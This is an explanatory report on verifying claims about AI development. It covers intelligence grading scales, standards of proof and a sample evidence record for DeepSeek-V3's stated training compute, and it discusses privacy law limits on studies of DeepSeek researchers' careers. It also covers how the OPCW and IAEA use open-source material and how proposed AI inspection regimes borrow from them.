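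NATO forces and many police services condense such descriptions into a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

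A grade of F for a source or 6 for information means that the analyst has no basis for an opinion, so neither is the worst grade. The unnamed official's claim about Blackwell chips might have been graded F6 in February 2026. After the analysis of the V4 models, it could become F2, because the information had gained support but readers still knew nothing about the official.

C2 would be a reasonable grade for DeepSeek's V3 figure. The company had a commercial interest in looking efficient, but the parts of its report that outsiders can check have held up. An analyst who overlooked the copied wording in the House letter might wrongly raise the grade to C1.

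The two scales are supposed to be independent, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. In practice people struggle to separate them. When US Army researchers examined grades from field exercises in the 1960s, most were matching pairs, such as B2 or C3. The grades also have no agreed numerical meaning, so they can't be used in calculations. They work best as a short label next to a written explanation.

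### Standards of proof

Commissions of inquiry usually require "reasonable grounds to believe" for their findings. The UN commission on North Korea (2014) considered this standard met when it had a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened. Some bodies have used several levels. The UN-backed truth commission for El Salvador (1993) labelled the evidence for its findings "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", the last meaning that more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it.

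El Salvador's lowest level corresponds roughly to a probability above 50 per cent. "Reasonable grounds" has no agreed percentage, and lawyers disagree about whether it is a lower standard. Criminal courts also decline to quantify "beyond reasonable doubt", though the ICC's judges have usually looked for corroboration.

The standard of proof depends on the consequences of a mistake, so an analyst's probability can't determine it. A 60 per cent chance that DeepSeek understated its training tokens would justify asking the company for its logs, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions, because the accusation would be wrong four times in ten. A body has to choose the standard before it sees the evidence, or it will be tempted to accept weaker evidence against governments it already distrusts.

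### Do structured methods improve the judgement?

Intelligence agencies also teach methods for reaching a judgement. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Someone using ACH lists the possible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

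Three explanations for DeepSeek's figure are worth considering. The figure may be right, the company may have understated both its tokens and its hours, or it may have trained V3 on H100s and reported them as H800s. The arithmetic is consistent with all three, because the two chips calculate equally fast. The Hopper traces in the model and SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s are also consistent with all three. More evidence of these kinds would not help show which explanation is right, but training logs, purchase invoices, the cluster's electricity records or testimony from DeepSeek's engineers could.

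The experimental results for ACH are disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested it on 24 people and found that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among those who had never worked as analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem whose correct answer the researchers could calculate. The half who had just learned ACH and used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained half. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

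A statistical correction worked much better. Many analysts had given the competing explanations probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's numbers so that they did, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. The gain may be smaller in real cases, because the test problem was artificial and supplied all the information needed. But the procedure takes little effort. A body could have several analysts write down their probabilities before they discuss a case, and reserve ACH for finding out what evidence is missing.

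### A one-page record

The record should quote the original source, because later versions pick up errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI research tools, includes the statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. Somebody had read the decimal point in 2.788M as a comma, which multiplied the figure by a thousand. At that figure, training on 2,048 chips would have taken about 155 years. The AI model checking the statement caught this error but wrongly described the $5.6 million training cost as an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's report. The report gives $5.576 million, yet the human reviewer marked the model's judgement as correct.

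An AI verification body's record for the claim might look like this. The two analysts and their estimates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much computing time did the final training of DeepSeek-V3 take? |
| Claim | 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the main phase, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for later training |
| Outside the claim | Earlier research, trial runs, and the company's other chips |
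| Original source | DeepSeek, technical report, December 2024. PDF, hash value and timestamp token in the capture log |
| Source's interests | Looking efficient, and appearing to comply with export rules |
| Grade | C2 |
| Consistency check | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, a third of the 16-bit peak. Passed |
| Separate evidence | Unemployment Labs: the model matches Hopper chips, but the test cannot tell an H800 from an H100 |
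| Repeats, given no extra weight | Zhao and colleagues; House Select Committee on the CCP |
| Evidence on other questions | Patel and colleagues on total chips; Reuters on a later model |
| Explanations still open | DeepSeek understated tokens and hours together; DeepSeek used H100s |
| Judgement 1 | A run of the stated size would take 2 to 4 million Hopper GPU-hours: almost certain (95–99%) |
| Judgement 2 | The real total was within a quarter of 2.788 million: likely (55–80%) |
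| Judgement 3 | The figure includes all the compute spent on developing V3: almost no chance (1–5%) |
| Confidence | High for judgements 1 and 3. Moderate for judgement 2, because only DeepSeek has the logs and the token count |
| Standard of proof | Judgement 2 meets "reasonable grounds to believe" but not "beyond reasonable doubt" |
| What could change judgement 2 | Training logs, invoices, electricity records or an engineer's testimony |
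| Prepared | December 2026, by two analysts who separately put judgement 2 at 65% and 75% |

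## A study of DeepSeek's researchers and the limits set by privacy law

DeepSeek's technical reports name the people who worked on each model, and the V3 report marks with an asterisk those who had since left the company. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used the author lists of five DeepSeek papers to reconstruct the careers of the company's researchers. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, published the study that April.

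### From author lists to careers

Zegart and Johnston looked up 223 names in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic papers run by a nonprofit. They found profiles for 211 people, and 201 of them had at least one known affiliation, such as a university or company. A program then sorted each person's affiliations by date.

| Affiliations | People (of 201) |
|---|---|
| At least one in China, past or present | 197 (98%) |
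| Only in China | 111 (55%) |
| At least one in the United States, past or present | 49 (24%) |
| Most recent one in China | 171 (85%) |
| Most recent one in the United States | 15 (7%) |

Of the 49 researchers with American experience, 31 had only one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers by itself, and that the United States trains others who then leave.

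They also dispute the popular story that novices built DeepSeek's models. The 31 people credited on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team, had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on a document about OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with everyone credited on the OpenAI document. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

The study names all 31 members of the Key Team and traces the careers of some of them, and of other authors, from country to country. Zegart and Johnston don't describe contacting any of these people.

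Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, published a policy brief by the same researchers in May 2025. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution released an update that added two papers and raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only Chinese affiliations. The 85 with unknown affiliations make this figure less certain than the one from a year earlier, which left out 22 people. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if none of the 85 had worked only in China, to 65 per cent, if all of them had.

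### When two people share a profile

OpenAlex takes most affiliations from the addresses printed on papers and uses software to decide which papers belong to the same person. Chinese names are difficult for such software because many different names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested a new matching method that made no false matches with names in Chinese characters, but about 5 per cent of its matches were wrong with romanised names. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex profile with 19,030 publications, or one a day for 52 years.

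The Hoover study probably contains such errors. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, took both his degrees at Zhejiang University, yet the study counts him among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Its list of the researchers' American institutions includes a children's hospital, a charity for infants and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. Some of the recorded moves may therefore have been made by other people with the same names.

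Profiles that wrongly merge different people tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of researchers who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent. That would strengthen the study's main conclusion but weaken its findings on people returning from America. Profiles that wrongly split one person in two have the opposite effect, because they omit part of the person's career.

The update gives another reason for caution. It counts 31 people named on all seven papers, who should be the same 31 as in the first study. There, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had only Chinese ones, but the update puts that number at ten. Some may have gone abroad in the meantime, or OpenAlex may have revised their profiles.

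### How careers can reveal a project

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An AI verification body could look for similar gaps in publishing, or for specialists moving to one place. If twenty engineers who build large chip clusters all took jobs in the city named in the tender notice, that would support the notice, because twenty careers are much harder to fake than a tender. But the engineers might be building an ordinary cloud service, and researchers often stop publishing when they join a company.

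The same data can harm the people it describes. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

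By September, the approval rule also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). It was not a complete ban, and Bloomberg could not tell whether it applied to every restricted employee's family. Separate national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

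None of these reports links the restrictions to outside studies. Chinese officials can also get a staff list from DeepSeek, so they probably learned little from Hoover's list of names. The career histories are more dangerous, especially where they are wrong. An engineer asking permission to attend a conference could have to explain years that somebody else spent in America. Researchers in the United States face a similar risk. American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 over alleged undisclosed links to China and dropped the case a year later.

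### Repeating the study under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if that person published it. It applies to organisations based in the EU, and to organisations elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It therefore largely does not apply to a Californian study of people who mostly live in China. But if a private university in Paris repeated the study, the GDPR would cover all 223 authors, wherever they lived.

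Privacy law can limit the republication of data that is already public, as a case from Finland shows. Anyone there can ask to see how much a person earned and paid in tax. In 2002 a newspaper published these details for 1.2 million people, and a related company later offered them by text message. Finnish authorities banned publication on that scale, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that the ban did not violate freedom of expression.

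The Paris university would first need a lawful basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires a genuine purpose, processing necessary for that purpose, and a balance against the interests of the people concerned. A researcher who signs a paper expects readers to see their name and employer, but is less likely to expect a report on national rivalry to trace their whole career. The university could therefore justify counting career paths more easily than publishing those of named researchers.

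It would also have to tell the authors that it held their data. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must notify that person, normally within a month. The notice must give the organisation's identity, its purpose and legal basis, the source of the data, how long it will keep the data or how it will decide when to delete them, and the person's rights. The organisation is exempt if giving notice would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aims of the work, but it must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the notice.

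Poland's regulator read the first exception narrowly in 2019, when it fined the business information company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had copied details of millions of traders from public registers, but emailed only the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had. For the rest, it put a notice on its website, arguing that writing to them would cost too much. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed objected to its use of their data. A university with 223 names would struggle to argue that notifying them took excessive effort, though it might have trouble finding addresses. A monitor of a suspected secret project could more plausibly use the second exception, since a letter to each engineer would alert the company.

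Researchers may also keep data longer than others, and national law can limit people's rights to see or correct their data where those rights would seriously impair the research. In return, researchers must have safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. EU countries must also exempt journalism and academic writing from many of the rules where freedom of expression requires it, but the exemptions vary by country. They might cover the Paris university's published article but not a database that the university kept updating for a government.

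The French regulator CNIL applied these rules to career data in December 2024, when it fined KASPR €240,000. The company sold a browser extension that revealed LinkedIn users' contact details from a database of about 160 million contacts. It had collected details that some users had chosen to hide from most visitors. It began telling people about the collection only after about four years, and then only in English. KASPR also restarted a five-year storage period whenever someone changed job or employer, so it could indefinitely hold the data of anyone who moved at least once every five years. A monitor that tracks job moves could easily make the same mistake.

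### China's rules on public data and foreign requests

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also applies to organisations abroad that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China, and requires them to have a representative there. The Hoover study could well fall under it, although Chinese regulators would find it hard to enforce a fine against an American university. They could, however, put the university on a list of foreign organisations to which nobody in China may send personal information.

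Article 27 allows anyone to use lawfully public information within a "reasonable" scope, unless the person clearly refuses. Any use that would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests requires consent. Counting authors by university would probably be acceptable, but publishing a named engineer's supposed years in America might not be if it could affect their permission to travel.

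Article 41 would matter more to an AI verification body. It forbids organisations from giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies personal information stored in China without official approval. China's Data Security Law has a similar rule for data of every kind. It is unclear whether a treaty body would count as a foreign law enforcement agency, so a DeepSeek manager who sent it a staff list might break the law even if China had signed the AI agreement. But Article 41 also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so negotiators could write the approval into the agreement.

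### The Protocol's three tests and the mosaic effect

The Berkeley Protocol adapts the GDPR's principle of data minimisation for investigators. OHCHR advises them to collect information only for a purpose they can state, and only if collecting it is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. The purpose of the Hoover study, for example, might be to find out how many DeepSeek researchers had trained abroad. Counting them requires individual career histories, but the published version does not need to link those histories to names. Collecting the researchers' home addresses or family photographs would be unnecessary. Following all 223 people's social media accounts every day might produce a few relevant facts, but would probably be disproportionate.

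OHCHR also warns that continuous monitoring or long-term storage of personal data may require extra permission in some countries. An investigator should consider how much privacy a person can reasonably expect in each online space. Obtaining information under false pretences may violate that person's privacy, and a court may exclude evidence because of such a violation.

Removing names doesn't always protect people, because data sets that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined. OHCHR calls this the mosaic effect. The Hoover study's table of American institutions contains no names, but 59 of its 65 rows each represent a single person. DeepSeek publishes its author lists and OpenAlex is open to all, so a reader could search for the one author linked to a particular hospital.

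One remedy is to publish figures only for groups that meet a minimum size. With a minimum of ten, the study could still have reported 20 researchers at Peking University and 16 at Tsinghua University, but it would have had to combine the American institutions by region or type. Frequent updates can also expose individuals. If a monitor reports 12 engineers in a city in May and 11 in June, anyone who knows who left can identify which record disappeared.

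### Immunity from national courts

National privacy law may not bind an international organisation directly. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations is immune from legal process unless it waives that immunity, and its archives are inviolable. Other organisations get similar protection from their own treaties or agreements with host countries. An AI verification body would need it too, because otherwise a government under investigation could ask a friendly country's courts to open the body's files, or an employee of the accused company could sue to have evidence erased.

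Immunity also leaves a wrongly identified engineer with no court to complain to. In October 2018 the UN system adopted ten principles for personal data that partly address this. Its organisations should process data fairly and for specified purposes, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and retain it only as long as those purposes require. They should tell people how to request access, correction or deletion, unless this would defeat the purpose of the processing. Before passing data on, they should check that the recipient will protect it.

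The principles require each organisation to have ways to ensure it complies, but they create no outside regulator. They also wouldn't automatically bind a body outside the UN system. Interpol, the international police organisation, offers a stronger model. People can ask an independent commission to check or delete the data Interpol holds about them, and the commission's decisions bind Interpol.

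Immunity does not necessarily extend to suppliers either. Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes photographs of faces from the web, argued that British privacy law did not cover it because its customers were foreign police forces and governments. A British tribunal rejected that argument in October 2025, without deciding whether the regulator's fine of £7.5 million was justified. A company that scraped job histories for an AI verification body could therefore face fines even if the body could not. The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad also apply to transfers to international organisations, so a European university would need a lawful way to share its files with the body.

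### Keeping evidence and deleting names

OHCHR considers it as serious a risk to collect too little as to collect too much. A job advertisement that looks trivial in 2027 might help investigators in 2035 to date a secret project. But the same reasoning would justify keeping everything about everyone. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data needed for a legal claim, or for research that erasure would seriously impair. Neither exception covers a general collection of career data that no inquiry is using.

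The body could avoid much of the conflict by storing names separately from the facts about people's careers. These periods are only examples.

| Record | Who may open it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals, in groups of at least ten | Everyone | Never |
| Career histories under code numbers | Analysts on the case | After two years, unless an inquiry needs them |
| The key linking codes to names | One custodian outside the team | With the career histories |
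| Original captures behind a finding | Evidence staff, and the accused government's expert under supervision | When nobody can still challenge the finding, with a review every five years |
| Access log | An independent auditor | Five years after the records it covers |

The codes should be random rather than hashes of the names, because anyone could hash the names on DeepSeek's author lists and look for matches. Even with random codes, an unusual career can identify a person, so coded histories still need protection. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The data generally remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key.

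The access log deters misuse only if somebody checks it for cases such as an analyst looking up a former colleague. At each review date, a person outside the investigation should decide whether the original purpose still applies. Storage should end automatically unless that person gives a written reason to extend it.

Before deleting anything connected with an accusation, the body should check whether it could help the accused. For example, an engineer's history might show that they worked on weather forecasting rather than the suspected model. The body should suspend deletion while a dispute is open and notify the accused government before resuming it.

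The body can delete one capture without damaging the rest of the archive. If it timestamped 1,024 captures together in a Merkle tree, it can erase one file and keep only its hash, and the other 1,023 proofs will still work. For short records, the body should add a random number before hashing, as with redacted leaks, and destroy that number along with the file.

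## Chemical and nuclear inspectors' use of online material, and the AI proposals that borrow from it

Two international inspectorates already use online material to help judge whether states are keeping their treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) combined online material with chemical samples and witness statements to investigate a gas attack in Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds online material every day to a database on nuclear programmes. One proposal for AI would create a database modelled directly on the IAEA's, and others give open sources a smaller role.

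### Two investigations of the Douma attack

On the evening of 7 April 2018, as Syrian government forces attacked the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, reports of a chemical attack on two buildings began to spread on social media. Such reports prompted the OPCW to investigate, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice's *The OPCW Corroborates Findings Revealing the use of Chemical Weapons in Douma* (2019). The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reached the buildings two weeks later, after the government had taken the town. A second group, the Investigation and Identification Team, later looked for the perpetrators and reported its findings in OPCW (2023).

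| | Fact-Finding Mission, March 2019 | Identification Team, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone use a chemical weapon? | Who used it? |
| Access to the site | Visited both buildings | None, because Syria refused |
| Finding | Someone used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, and two yellow gas cylinders were a "possible" source | At least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped the cylinders, and the gas killed 43 people |
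| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds |

The first mission did not assign blame because that was outside its mandate, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explains. It also found no evidence of the nerve agents that some parties had alleged, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019).

Online material played a modest part in the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission's 2019 report on Douma. In a passage quoted by Syrians for Truth and Justice, the mission wrote that it had used videos and photos "primarily for planning activities" and had also compared them with what it had collected itself. *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019), a press release carried by Diplomat Magazine, lists the mission's site visits, interviews, environmental and biomedical samples, and studies of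 toxicology and ballistics.

The second team could not visit Douma, and Syria reported in July 2021 that an airstrike had destroyed the cylinders, so the team relied much more on images. It reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It inherited 39 of the statements and nearly all the sample data, so its report does not independently confirm the first one. But it did consult new experts, including a toxicologist who had never worked on the case and who received anonymised accounts from 55 people.

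### How the team checked the images

The team interviewed witnesses about how people had recorded the videos and about the places and individuals in them. It compared images from different sources and hired two specialists in geolocation and open-source research. A forensic institute extracted the metadata. The team trusted the images because of "the combination, consistency, and corroboration of different sources of information" rather than any single check.

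It then used them together with other evidence.

| Question | What images showed | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cylinders release chlorine? | Apparent frost on one cylinder, and rust spreading on the other | Traces of chlorine exposure in wood from both buildings |
| When did the victims die? | Stiffened bodies in footage from the early hours of 8 April | Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40 |
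| Did the cylinders fall from the air? | Roof bars bent inwards, and the imprint of a metal mesh on one cylinder | Simulations and drop tests |
| Whose aircraft dropped them? | Posts placing an elite Syrian unit, the Tiger Forces, in the area | Take-off records, and satellite images of the unit's helicopters at Dumayr airbase |

The frost shows what a sequence of images can add. In a video filmed soon after the attack, the top of the rooftop cylinder looks white. In pictures from the next day it is yellow, and a photograph from 9 April shows marks like dried droplets. Liquefied gas cools a cylinder sharply as it escapes, so frost that later melted would explain all three observations. Poor lighting would not explain the droplet marks, though it might make yellow paint look white in one video.

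The sighting times are also consistent with a flight from Dumayr to Douma. Observers recorded two helicopters leaving Dumayr at 19:00 and one over Douma, about 32 kilometres away, at 19:10. A helicopter flying at 250 kilometres an hour covers that distance in just under eight minutes. However, Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria. The team attributed the attack to Syria partly because it had no conclusive sign of another operator, and partly because it had blamed Syrian helicopters for similar attacks at Ltamenah and Saraqib, a reason that depends on the team's own earlier reports being correct.

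The team also listed evidence it did not rely on. At least two sources said that Syrian officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the team could not corroborate this well enough. It had an alleged transcript of a radio call between the base and a helicopter with the call sign "Dika 427", but the time of the call did not fit. It also could not determine whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders. These admissions make the main finding more credible, because a team set on blaming Syria would have been tempted to use the transcript.

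Online counts can be incomplete even when the images are genuine. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) notes that Bellingcat's survey, published within days of the attack, had found at least 34 bodies in one building. The OPCW later put the number of deaths there at 43, so the survey's minimum was correct but well below the total.

### Was the attack staged?

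Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. The OPCW divided this claim into allegations it could test, including that patients were fake, that bodies had been brought from elsewhere, that bleach had been poured around the rooms, and that the cylinders had been carried upstairs or dropped from a neighbouring building.

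The chemical evidence counts strongly against bleach. Pine and other conifer wood from both buildings contained bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol, and chlorine is the only chemical that on its own produces both. At the building where people died, the traces were strongest near the cylinder and weakest in the street. To imitate this pattern, someone would have had to apply different strengths of bleach in the right places without knowing where inspectors would take samples.

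But someone could have produced the same chemistry and the frost by carrying a full cylinder to the roof and opening it. The case against that version of the staging claim depends on the impact damage. One expert calculated that a cylinder would need a vertical speed of about 55 metres a second to make a crater like the one on the roof. Without air resistance, an object has to fall about 154 metres to reach that speed (55² / (2 × 9.81)), which fits the team's minimum drop height of 175 metres. At the other site, the only taller building close enough was about 15 metres higher, but in the simulations the cylinder had to fall about 140 metres.

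The team reasoned that the stiffened victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before they appeared in the footage. Sixteen hours before 4 a.m. is noon the previous day, so the estimate excludes people killed days earlier but not people killed elsewhere that afternoon. The team also saw no wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel, which makes death in the day's conventional bombardment less likely.

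Russia objected that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, whereas the damage implied a drop from less than 1,000. The team replied that the attack took place after sunset and that pilots it had consulted considered such a height feasible. The team could have checked both positions against official flight records, but neither Syria nor Russia provided any.

### The dissenting engineer

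In May 2019 somebody leaked an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee. Henderson concluded that the cylinders had probably been "manually placed", according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW document* (2019). In a statement reproduced in Al-Bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* (2019), the OPCW responded that it had considered and weighed all information.

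*How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a briefing by critics who believe the attack was staged, reports another reason for leaving the assessment out of the 2019 report. It quotes the OPCW's view that the question of manual placement was "outside of the mandate and methodology of the FFM" (the Fact-Finding Mission). The critics call this reasoning fallacious, and they have a point, because the mission itself commissioned three expert studies of the impacts. But how the cylinders arrived also bears on who was responsible, which the mission had no power to decide.

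The second team did consider Henderson's assessment. One of the main arguments for staging was that the hole in the bedroom roof was too small for the cylinder and its metal frame, but the team's experts concluded that it was large enough. They also described how the cylinder could have bounced off the floor onto the bed where inspectors found it. The three studies from the first investigation are still not public, however, so outsiders cannot compare them with Henderson's work.

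Robinson argues in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* that victims found in piles must have collapsed too quickly for chlorine to be the cause. The 2023 report puts the chlorine released in the building at 1,000 parts per million or more, and states that levels above 400 can kill within minutes. Its gas models indicated that lethal concentrations would have reached the second floor within 60 seconds.

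### Objections to how the OPCW handled the evidence

Some of the criticisms concern how evidence was handled rather than chemistry or ballistics. The most serious is that nobody preserved the scene. The second team compared photographs from 8, 11 and 21 April and a video published on 20 April, and found that people had removed a wheel axle, added two cloths, turned the rooftop cylinder and taken away most of its frame before inspectors arrived. Russian military police were guarding both buildings by the time the inspectors visited. The team judged the changes "immaterial" to its overall analysis. That is reasonable for the crater, which nobody could easily move, but less so for the frame, whose position might have helped show how the cylinder landed.

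Other objections concern timestamps. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, from the same circle of critics, criticises the mission for excluding files without timestamps but keeping some with wrong ones. This could be a sound choice. If a phone's clock is an hour fast, an analyst can correct the times of all its videos once one of them shows an event of known time, but a file with no timestamp can't be corrected this way. The analyst has to record the correction for each file. Robinson points to a picture of a victim with foam around the mouth that seems to have been taken later than one without foam. Interpreting this sequence requires reliable times for both pictures.

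Critics who compared the published report with a leaked draft also say the final version played down online images in which bodies changed position during the night. Rescuers may well have moved the bodies while searching for survivors, but a report is harder to attack if it mentions such movement and explains it.

In May 2019, the OPCW circulated separate written responses to technical comments from Syria and Russia (OPCW, 2019). In 2021 and 2022, before completing the second investigation, it asked both governments for concrete information. Syria did not reply, and Russia said that the decision creating the team exceeded the organisation's powers.

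The team's internal records seem stronger than its published ones. It kept its files on a network with no outside connection and logged each item's movements and transfers in an audit trail that staff could not alter. The OPCW describes numbered seals, control samples and checks at each laboratory for physical samples. Its account of these procedures covers online captures in only one sentence, which mentions "steps to capture and protect results from open-source searches".

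The report gives readers less detail about its sources. It credits photographs of the victims only to "open source", with no address or capture date. It also redacts a Syrian general's name in one sentence and prints it in the next. This did no harm, because the name appears elsewhere in the report, but the same mistake could expose a witness.

### The IAEA's Open Source Information System

The OPCW gathered most of its Douma material after an alleged violation, but the IAEA has to notice signs of undeclared nuclear work before anyone makes an allegation. The Niger and Iran documents showed the risk of depending on what governments hand over. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the Open Source Information System (OSIS), the IAEA's internal database for open sources.

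1. A program searches the web for chosen keywords about nuclear materials, technologies and the stages of producing and using nuclear fuel. It collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and can also save photographs, video and audio.
2. New items enter the database twice a day.
3. Software tags each one with the country, facility, publisher and part of the fuel cycle. An AI model also predicts how relevant the item is.
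4. An analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards the item and corrects any wrong tags.
5. The IAEA uses the confirmed items in its review of each country's nuclear programme, which takes place roughly once a year.

In that review, analysts compare what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and all other information, including open sources. Suppose a university publishes a paper about experiments at a laboratory that its government has not declared. The paper might describe work that needs no declaration, or give the wrong address, but the analyst can use it to decide which declaration to reread and what to ask the government or the inspectors.

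The steps resemble the Berkeley Protocol's monitoring and preliminary assessment more than its content verification. The AI model ranks items by relevance, so a well-made forgery about a secret enrichment plant could get a very high score. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on the human check. An analyst with 60 new items and an hour to review them has one minute for each, which is enough to reject an irrelevant article but not to geolocate a photograph.

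Automatic collection can also make circular reporting worse. If forty websites copy one news agency's story, the program may save forty items under different publishers' names. The keywords also limit what analysts can see. An AI version that searched Chinese sites only for the usual term for "data centre" could miss notices about a 智算中心, or "intelligent computing centre".

### A public database for AI

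Krawec asked whether each of 24 IAEA tools could have a counterpart for AI models or computing power, considering technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt the tool, and how soon they could.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, company announcements, papers, patents, leaks, social media posts and chip shipments | High |
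| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about compute, incidents and safety tests | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Data centres confidentially report all their chips and other hardware | Low |

The database scores highly mainly because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. But the IAEA's version is useful largely because analysts can compare open sources with declarations and inspections. For AI, the closest counterpart to a nuclear declaration is the hardware inventory, which Krawec rates low because it would need an international body with the power to demand it. The database could therefore exist for years before analysts had much to check it against. During that time, if it contained the tender notice for 2,000 servers, its users could not tell whether the government had declared the building.

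Making the database public would let more people find mistakes, which the IAEA's internal system does not allow. But it would also let a company see which of its traces outsiders had noticed, and plant misleading ones. Krawec includes leaks and social media posts, which would also raise problems of forgery, source protection and privacy.

Krawec proposes tags for country, company, AI model and hardware, but none for whether anyone has authenticated an item, who has held it or how confident the analyst is. The nearest thing to an authentication rule is Krawec's advice to use several streams so that "information can be corroborated across the different streams". Krawec accepts that coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete" and recommends an international research initiative to develop "formal standards for verifying AI development, which also do not exist".

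### Open sources in other AI proposals

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would have to establish that declared computing followed the rules, that known data centres had no unreported uses, and that nobody had hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Open sources can help most with the last of these, by suggesting where to look.

The study's summary describes open sources only as "supplements" and sets no test for when they are good enough to act on, though an appendix to the study covers acting on ambiguous findings. The study also recommends caution with tools that could be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any action. That requirement would protect an accused government if one rival misread a photograph, but not if a forgery deceived every party whose approval was needed.

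Baker and colleagues also consider what to do when a government refuses to cooperate. An agreement could make refusal a breach, and inspectors could presume that it concealed a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Douma investigators, more cautiously, recorded Syria's refusal to let them in but based their finding on evidence from the cylinders, samples, witnesses and flights. An AI inspectorate could treat refusal as a procedural breach but not as proof of a secret data centre, since a government may refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets.

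Two other proposals from 2025 also focus on checking how AI chips are used: a report by Oxford researchers on verifying AI agreements, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training compute and track chips. Governments could also share intelligence and request inspections of suspicious sites. A tender notice or satellite image could prompt such a request, so a forged one could send inspectors into an innocent company's data centre.
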